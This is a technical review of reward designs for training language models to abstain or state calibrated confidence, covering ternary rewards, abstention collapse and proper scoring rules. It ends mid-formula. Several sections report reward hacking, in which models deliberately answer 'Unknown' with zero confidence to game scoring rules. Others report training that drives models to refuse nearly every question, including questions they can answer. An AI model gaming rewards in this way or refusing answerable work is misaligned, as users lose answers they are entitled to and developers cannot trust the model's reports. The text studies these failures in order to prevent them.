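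A model's hallucination rate can also rise because it gets more answers right. If, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more that it now leaves unanswered, its wrong answers would stay at 22 but the questions it didn't get right would drop from 32 to 31. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. This effect contributed to the increase that Artificial Analysis (2026) found on the earlier questions, where the rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and right answers rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the net score didn't change.

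Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests achieve little while the main rankings still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight in its overall Intelligence Index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. A newer ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026) goes further, though it covers only models built for making decisions. It bases the headline score on both correctness and confidence, so a wrong answer loses more when the model gave it high confidence. Two of its tests also include an option to decline, phrased in ten different ways.

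## What happens when abstaining earns its own reward?

The ternary reward gives an abstention a value of its own: a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model answers a question with probability a, and its answers to that question are right with probability q, its average reward is

a × [q(1 + L) − L].

The bracket is the value of answering, so following Chow's rule gives the highest average.

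Researchers use different scales for the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the best policy, so only where the abstention reward falls between the other two matters. The probability of being correct above which the model should answer is c for rewards of 1, c and 0, and (1 + r)/2 for rewards of 1, r and −1.

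The extra value changes what the model learns from a hard question under GRPO. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, this group has no effect. Under the ternary reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the group also contains enough right answers, the average reward rises above 0 and training discourages the abstention instead.

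### Fewer errors, at a price

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with L = 1 and tested them on four question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The averages for Llama were:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| No documents, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
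| No documents, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |
| Documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Documents, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Documents, ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Without documents, the ternary reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and about one in thirty of the right ones. Qwen lost more of its right answers, falling from 22.7% correct to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, every model trained with the ternary reward still scored slightly below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

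Larger penalties should produce more cautious models. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained a separate model for each penalty:

- With L = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.
- With L = 1, 2 or 5, it got under 2% wrong. It abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.
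- With L = 10, it got under 1% wrong, but only after abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 that had fallen to 10%.
- With L = 20, it abstained on everything.

The last result was a training failure, because the model trained at L = 10 scores 0.56 points per puzzle when the penalty is 20, while abstaining on every puzzle scores 0.

The change was smoother with the larger Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. At L = 1, the model got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. A single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted only weakly, though in the right direction, and did worse than the models trained separately for each penalty.

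Mohamadi and colleagues also gave each problem first to the most cautious model, then passed it to a less cautious one each time a model abstained. On mathematics, this reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, close to the accuracy of a majority vote over sixteen attempts.

### Quitting partway through

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* treats every token as a chance to stop. The system estimates

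V = chance that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far,

and stops as soon as V falls below r, the reward for abstaining. If V is accurate, this can't lower the average reward, because the system gives up a continuation worth V for an abstention worth more. A rule that checks only once, at a fixed point, can still do better in one case: when an attempt looks hopeless early on but recovers before the check.

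The researchers estimated V with a probe, which they trained by labelling every position in an attempt according to whether the attempt succeeded.

The methods were compared at the same rate of abstention. On olympiad problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of problems, it got 64% of the rest right with continuous checking, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at the start or at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 43% right when it answered everything, the figures were 91% and 75%. Abstaining this often also reduced the number of problems solved. With continuous checking, Phi-3-mini gave about 6 right answers per hundred problems, down from 16.

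Waiting for evidence also uses tokens. At 10% abstention, continuous checking saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe that decided before the model generated any, and at 90% abstention it saved 92–95% as many. The estimate only has to rank attempts correctly to reach a chosen rate of abstention, but it also has to be calibrated to apply a chosen value of r.

### When training ends in total abstention

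The puzzle model that stopped answering at L = 20 is not the only such case. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with rewards of 1, r and −1. Before training, without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
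|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But Granite abstained much more often as soon as the threshold rose above its original accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above the threshold in every row, and Qwen never stopped answering.

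The opposite failure occurred on open-ended mathematics. Granite almost never abstained on these problems before training, so RL had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with r = −0.25, Granite still abstained on none of them.

Search agents can collapse at a far lower reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia, rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. When abstaining also earned 0, the agent got 49% of the test questions right. When abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained 99.9% of the time. It averaged 0.05 points, although it could have learned to earn about ten times as much. An agent that first learned from 5,000 example searches didn't collapse, even when abstaining earned 0.8.

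Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. They sampled groups of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the start of training. Most of the groups with any training signal about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group an abstention always gets a positive advantage, so training pushes a model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to improve its answers.

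### Fitting the reward to the question

Gao and colleagues let the reward for abstaining depend on the other replies in the group:

- If at least one reply is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1.
- If no reply is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1.

This rule can't escape the trap by itself. If a model abstains nearly every time, its groups rarely contain a right answer, so the rule classes almost every question as unknown and rewards more abstaining. Training therefore has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a plain right-or-wrong reward, under which groups without a right answer have no effect. The second uses the new rule throughout. The results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, were:

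| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed ternary reward (L = 1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Whether KARL is an improvement depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Compared with the fixed reward, KARL raised the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 5.2 points, so it scores higher only if L is below 1.5. It scores higher than the right-or-wrong reward only if L is above 0.5. On biomedical questions, it scores higher than the fixed reward until L reaches about 3.4.

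Zhang and colleagues instead estimate, before this stage of training, the chance p that the agent answers each question correctly. Abstaining then earns

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.02 on a question the agent gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering is the better choice when p is above about 25%. A fixed reward of 0.25 would set the same threshold, but the varying reward widens the gap between the two choices on questions far from it. A second term lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

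| Agent trained on example searches first | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Varying reward, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The varying reward kept 4 percentage points more right answers than the fixed one, with almost the same number of errors. It also prevented the agent without example searches from collapsing; that agent got 45.9% of questions right and abstained on 24.6%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had worked for Song, Shi and Zhao in mathematics, but gave erratic results here. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent without example searches abstained on 52% of the test questions, while the agent with them abstained on only 2%.

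### Why the pull back fades

The KL penalty should stop a model from drifting into total abstention, and Che and colleagues show why it can fail. They describe the decision to answer by a single number v, where

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

is the probability of answering. Raising v makes the model answer more often. For one question, the forces on v are

push from the reward = a(1 − a) × [q(1 + L) − L]

pull from the KL penalty = −a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀),

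where v₀ is the starting value. Both contain the factor a(1 − a). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand attempts. The reward's push fades because a model that never answers earns no reward from answering. The KL penalty's pull fades because KL is an average over the replies the current model writes, and answers it no longer writes hardly count.

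Total abstention also incurs only a small KL penalty. If the starting model answered 88% of the time and abstained otherwise, a model that always abstains has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points. The divergence would grow without limit as answers disappeared if it were averaged over the starting model's replies, but RL fine-tuning doesn't normally measure it that way.

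Fading forces don't cause the collapse by themselves. If every question had its own v, the brackets would still have the right signs, and each v would settle close to what Chow's rule requires. The collapse needs three conditions together:

1. Answering every question loses points on average, so the average q is below L/(1 + L).
2. The questions share the few parameters that set v, and the signal that distinguishes them can shift v only by a limited amount.
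3. Abstaining is an action the model can take during training.

Suppose L = 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. The model gets 95% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones right, and 80% of the questions are hard. Answering scores an average of +0.73 points on easy questions and −3.13 on hard ones, or about −2.36 overall. The hard questions push the shared parameters towards abstaining, so the model abstains on easy questions too.

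The average reward rises throughout training, even as the model stops answering. A developer watching the reward would see it climb from −2.36 to 0, the score for refusing everything. That is about 94% of the possible improvement, since the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, scores 0.15. Che and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The model can eventually recover by learning to separate the easy questions from the rest, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly it has to separate them.

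The proof covers simplified models that separate the decision to answer from the content of the answer. In an ordinary language model, the same weights produce both, so experiments are needed to determine whether the collapse happens there.

### How group normalization changes the threshold

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can also make models overconfident, adds a separate problem. Take a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one answer that earns R. The average reward is R/8 and the standard deviation is |R|√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

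(R − R/8) / (|R|√7/8) = +√7 if R is positive, −√7 if R is negative.

A right answer gets +√7 (about 2.65) and a wrong one −√7, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100. If the answer is right with probability q, the average is √7 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. Once abstentions are common, the effective threshold for answering is therefore 50%, whatever penalty L the developer chose.

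With L = 4.5, training encourages the model to answer questions it has a 50–82% chance of getting right, even though answering them loses on average under the stated penalty. As the model answers more often, the mix of responses in each group changes and training starts to discourage answering, so the model settles at roughly one answer per group on these questions. The group size then determines how often it abstains.

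With a low threshold, the error instead favors abstaining, which probably explains Zhang and colleagues' result with a reward of 0.05. In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 even though it earned only 0.05 more than the others. Once the agent abstains most of the time, an answer that is the only one in its group has to be right more than half the time to be reinforced on average, instead of more than 5% of the time.

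Some training systems discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that the collapse then takes fewer updates but the same number of sampled replies.

### The collapse in language models

To test the fading forces separately from normalization, Che and colleagues used RL without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, 80% of which it usually got wrong and 20% of which it nearly always got right. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering.

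They then tracked the model on 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model had stopped answering without losing the knowledge, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

A control run differed only in excluding the hard questions from the reward update. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse on the easy ones. By the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was 0, compared with 108 at the same step in the control, and the KL gradient for the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

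The 7B model was more cautious at the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It too collapsed into refusal by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. These results come from a single run.

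These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but the researchers built the training mixture to satisfy the first condition. The model also refused by producing a single token at a fixed position. The researchers didn't test models that decline in their own words, or models that reason before deciding, like the puzzle models.

Che and colleagues offer three reasons why Wei and colleagues' models kept answering. First, at L = 1 the true threshold is already 50%, so normalization doesn't change it. Second, questions chosen for training, or accompanied by documents, may be easy enough that answering all of them doesn't lose points. Third, a collapse also produces a rising reward over a training run of ordinary length, so a rising reward isn't evidence against collapse.

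The second reason is less convincing for the models without documents. Before training, they got only 23% and 32% of the test questions right, far below 50%, so the reason holds only if the training questions were much easier. The outcome also varied between implementations. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 51.5% of the time in Wei and colleagues' implementation, but 83.0% in Gao and colleagues' version of the same method, where it got only 11.9% right.

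### Keeping a signal when answers are rare

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They trained a small network in a simple maze with an easily reached safe square. When reaching that square earned 0.4, two standard RL methods both taught the network to go there every time. With one of the methods, every reward they tried from 0.3 upwards had this effect, while a reward of 0.1 made the network abandon the safe square. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, also collapsed on mathematics problems when abstaining earned 0.4.

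Their remedy replaces the average reward with logarithms. For each question, training maximises

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)),

where c sets the desired caution. As v changes, a changes at the rate a(1 − a), but log a changes at the rate 1 − a, which stays close to 1 when the model hardly ever answers. In practice the training program can reinforce a right answer only if one turns up among the sampled replies. The method is therefore better at keeping a model from sliding into total abstention than at rescuing one that is already there.

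The logarithms also change which policy is best. If a model's answers to a question are right with probability q, the formula gives its highest value when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), or always if q is at least c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model should answer 40% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it should always abstain.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five levels of caution, set in the prompt. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, moving from the least to the most cautious level cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 points, to at most 18%. But the most cautious level, c = 0.8, corresponds to a penalty of L = 4 for each wrong answer, and at that penalty the model still scores below zero. It does better than a model that always abstains only if the penalty is below about 2.

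The method can also help a model finish its task. In Minesweeper, where the agent can play safe by avoiding mines without clearing the board, a model trained only to win won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with the method at c = 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safe led the model to positions that were easier to win from. A model trained using standard RL with the same reward for playing safe never won a game.

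Che and colleagues remove the third condition instead. During training, their model always answers and reports its confidence, so it can't collapse into refusing every question. On the same mixture of questions, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But Che and colleagues used a linear layer to read the confidence from the model's activations, and didn't test confidence that a model writes out.

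An and Xu train the model to answer every question and then write "sure" or "unsure". The system groups ten answers to each question by meaning, as for semantic entropy. An answer marked "sure" earns the confidence reward if its group has at least five members, and one marked "unsure" earns it if the group is smaller. Correct answers earn a separate reward even when marked "unsure", so the model can still learn answers it is unsure about. After training on ParaRel, Llama-3-8B gave correct answers marked "sure" to 61.7% of trivia questions, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning. The original model, which answered everything, got 68.4% right. Like semantic entropy, the confidence reward measures agreement between answers, so it can't detect misconceptions that the model repeats every time.

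## Can models be rewarded for accurate confidence?

Developers can have the model answer every question and state its confidence, then reward it for correct answers and accurate confidence instead of for abstaining. Whoever deploys the model decides afterwards how confident it must be for an answer to be used. This works only if the reward favours stating the true probability of being right and doesn't make it worthwhile to answer badly.

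### Proper scoring rules

Let c be the confidence the model states and p the true chance that its answer is right. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A proper scoring rule is a score whose average is highest when c = p.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. Written as a reward, it is −(c − z)². The proof that it is proper takes two lines:

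average score = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

= −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on c, and it reaches its highest value, 0, when c = p. If p is 0.7, stating 70% gives an average of −0.21, while stating either 50% or 90% gives −0.25.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Under −|c − z|, with p still at 0.7, stating 70% averages −0.42 and stating 100% averages −0.30, so the score rewards overconfidence.

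Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its penalties have no limit, whereas the Brier score never falls below −1. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores −4.6, and one given with 99.9% confidence scores −6.9.

### Why the score fails on its own

These rules come from weather forecasting, where the forecaster can't affect the outcome. A language model writes both the answer and the forecast of whether that answer is correct, so it can affect the outcome it is forecasting.

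When a model has probability p of answering correctly and states p as its confidence, its Brier score averages −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 at p = 0.3. If the model instead replies "Unknown" and states a confidence of 0, the reply is certain to be wrong, so the stated confidence is accurate and the model scores 0, the highest possible score. This beats an honest attempt at any p between 0 and 1. When p is below 1/2, even a slight drop in accuracy raises the average score, provided the stated confidence drops with it.

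Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It doesn't require the model to plan anything. If one sampled reply says "Unknown" with 0% confidence and the others are honest attempts with an average reward of −0.21, RL fine-tuning will reinforce the "Unknown" reply.

### Adding a reward for being right

The fix that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed is to add the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

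reward = z − (c − z)².

When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. On the question with p = 0.3, an honest attempt receives 0.09 on average, and a deliberate failure still receives 0.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
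|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A right answer always earns at least 0, and a wrong one at most 0. The logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this, even with the correctness reward added. A right answer given with 10% confidence would earn 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30, while a wrong one given with the same confidence would earn −0.11. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other bounded proper scores if the reward for correctness is large enough.

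The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in that answer, in that order. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, and another on 15,000 maths problems. The table shows how each version did on the kind of question it was trained on. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

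| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Average squared error of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, same model plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness reward only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Maths, same model plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
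| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

RLCR removed most of the miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It did less to improve discrimination, the model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that stated 62% confidence in every HotpotQA answer would have a squared error of about 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. On maths, the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did. RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78 only when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1.

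Most of the calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its replies from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Accurate confidence can also improve the answers. When the RLCR model answered each question several times, weighting each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

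### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards allow hacking. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the average reward is

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

They call a scheme non-hackable if it has three properties:

- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: the average reward is highest when c = p.
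- Best effort: V(p) rises with p, so a better chance of being right always earns more.

Two conditions are enough to guarantee all three. Proper scoring requires the average reward to be level at c = p, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. Rearranged, this means that

f′(c) / (1 − c) = −g′(c) / c,

and both sides have to be positive. The other condition comes from the slope of V. By the product rule, V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)], and the bracket is zero. So V rises with p as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Because f rises and g falls, the gap is smallest at zero confidence, and a developer only has to check that f is at least as high as g there.

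RLCR only just passes, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score to improve calibration, f(0) drops to −1 and the scheme becomes hackable. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt is then worth 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while deliberate failure is worth 0. The next table gives the value of an honest attempt under four rewards, all of which give 0 for deliberate failure with zero confidence.

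| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + doubled Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The doubled weight should therefore make a model give up on questions it has less than a 50% chance of getting right, and the log version should make it give up when that chance is below about 65%.

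### Hacking in practice

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on two maths sets and two versions of HotpotQA. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can itself cause overconfidence. The results below are for a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random, which makes questions harder when the removed paragraphs were relevant.

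| Reward | Accuracy: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Rewarding only the Brier or log score drove accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets, even on easy maths problems that the correctness-only model solved 95% of the time. With the doubled weight, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

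This selective failure could be difficult to notice. A developer who watched only overall accuracy might see it rise during training because the model was improving on easy questions, even as it gave up on hard ones.

The data also affects whether a hackable reward leads to hacking. The doubled weight did almost no damage on the BigMath maths set, even on hard problems (31.9% accuracy, compared with 32.3% for correctness-only training), but it reduced accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty on DeepMath, the other maths set. Tan and colleagues don't yet know what causes the difference. A developer can also make the log score safe by reducing its weight and setting a minimum stated confidence. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum of about 0.5%, accuracy stayed level with correctness-only training.

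Most of the non-hackable rewards also stayed level. The clear exception was on DeepMath, where a model trained with a scheme that passes every test in the theory got 33% of the easy problems right, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. The theorem shows which policy earns the most reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### An average over every penalty

Non-hackable rewards have a close connection to Chow's rule. Suppose the model states c before anyone has fixed the penalty for a wrong answer. Someone then picks a threshold t, which corresponds to a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). The system gives the answer if c is at least t and abstains otherwise. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the total rewards are

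f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer,

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues prove that any scheme built this way is non-hackable if the weights are positive. They also prove that every non-hackable scheme has this form, except that it may add a constant to the reward for a right answer or subtract one from the reward for a wrong answer. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals give 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to training on all penalties at once, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues had to train a separate model for each.

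The weights also determine which errors in stated confidence lose more reward. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 20 points too high or too low loses 0.04 points of reward on average. With equal weights on all thresholds, the reward is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At p = 0.7, stating 90% then loses 0.13 points, while stating 50% loses 0.05. Tan and colleagues' models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident than the others. A developer may prefer this when overconfidence does more harm than excess caution, but the equal-weight scheme was also the one that lost 20 points of accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

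### Rewarding the confidence separately

Another way to prevent hacking is to stop the confidence score from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats the answer as a fixed part of the prompt. The model then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and only those tokens earn a reward. Because the answer is already fixed, the method can use the logarithmic score, with the extremes cut off to avoid infinite penalties.

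On TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe on the model's activations was about as well calibrated, with an error of 0.019, but had a lower AUROC of 0.817. Agreement among several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.821 and took far more computation. Calibration improved less in some other models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose error fell from 0.362 to 0.130, although its AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.893.

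*Rewarding Doubt* leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a developer who also wants better answers needs another stage of training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train answers and confidence together. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for accurate confidence.

An example with four replies to one question, three right and one wrong, shows why this might matter. The advantages for DCPO are calculated assuming equal weights for the two parts of its confidence target, which are the share of right answers in the group and whether the individual answer is right.

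| Reply | RLCR: all tokens | DCPO: reasoning and answer | DCPO: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, states 90% | +0.95 | +0.58 | +0.85 |
| Right, states 90% | +0.95 | +0.58 | +0.85 |
| Right, states 20% | −0.52 | +0.58 | −1.60 |
| Wrong, states 10% | −1.38 | −1.73 | −0.09 |

With a single reward, the update discourages the third reply's correct reasoning because the confidence stated after it was too low, whereas DCPO discourages only the stated confidence.

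Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Suppose half of a model's replies to a question are right, with an average confidence of 90%, and half are wrong, with an average confidence of 80%. Its overall average is 85%, which is too high. If one reply in a hundred changes from wrong to right, that average rises to 85.1%, but calibration requires it to fall.

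This argument is weaker than it looks because the proof holds the target accuracy constant when calculating the effect on calibration. In the example, accuracy also rises, from 50% to 51%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows from 35 points to 34.1. The proof also treats the confidence given with each reply as fixed, although a model can learn to state lower confidence in the same answer. The proof doesn't contradict the results of Damani and Tan, which show that a single reward can have an optimum that is both accurate and calibrated.

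The experiments disagree as well. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged the results over five maths tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison on the same model with eight maths tests.

| Method | Ma: accuracy | Ma: calibration error | Wang: accuracy | Wang: calibration error | Wang: AUROC |
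|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.37 | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Rewarding Doubt | – | – | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.81 |

In Ma's comparison, RLCR was 4.3 points less accurate than DCPO. When the researchers gave DCPO a single combined reward, its accuracy also fell to 57.3%, and its calibration error doubled. But correctness-only training was barely more accurate than RLCR when the prompt asked for a stated confidence. Its accuracy was 60.4% when the researchers took the confidence from token probabilities instead, so much of RLCR's apparent loss may come from having to state a confidence. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

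Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from RLCR. DCPO was slightly better calibrated in their test, while RLCR ranked answers better. A combined reward therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though it may in some training set-ups.

DCPO has a theoretical flaw of its own. It scores confidence by absolute error, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right. With equal weights, the confidence target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which answers are right, it does best under absolute error by always stating 20%, because most of the targets are 0.2. Squared error would favour 40%, the true rate. Replacing absolute error with squared error would remove the flaw, but it may matter little in practice, since DCPO's calibration was good in both comparisons.

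A model can also state its confidence before it answers and receive separate rewards for the confidence and the answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains the two together, each with its own advantage. It warns that training accuracy first and confidence afterwards can lead the model to refuse or give evasive answers, which make its confidence easier to get right. *Rewarding Doubt* guards against this by never rewarding the answer tokens during confidence training.

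### Confidence values the model never writes

All these methods can reinforce only the confidence values that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. For each model, fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

If the model writes the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the force on that value during training is

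πᵢ × (average reward for stating cᵢ − average reward overall).

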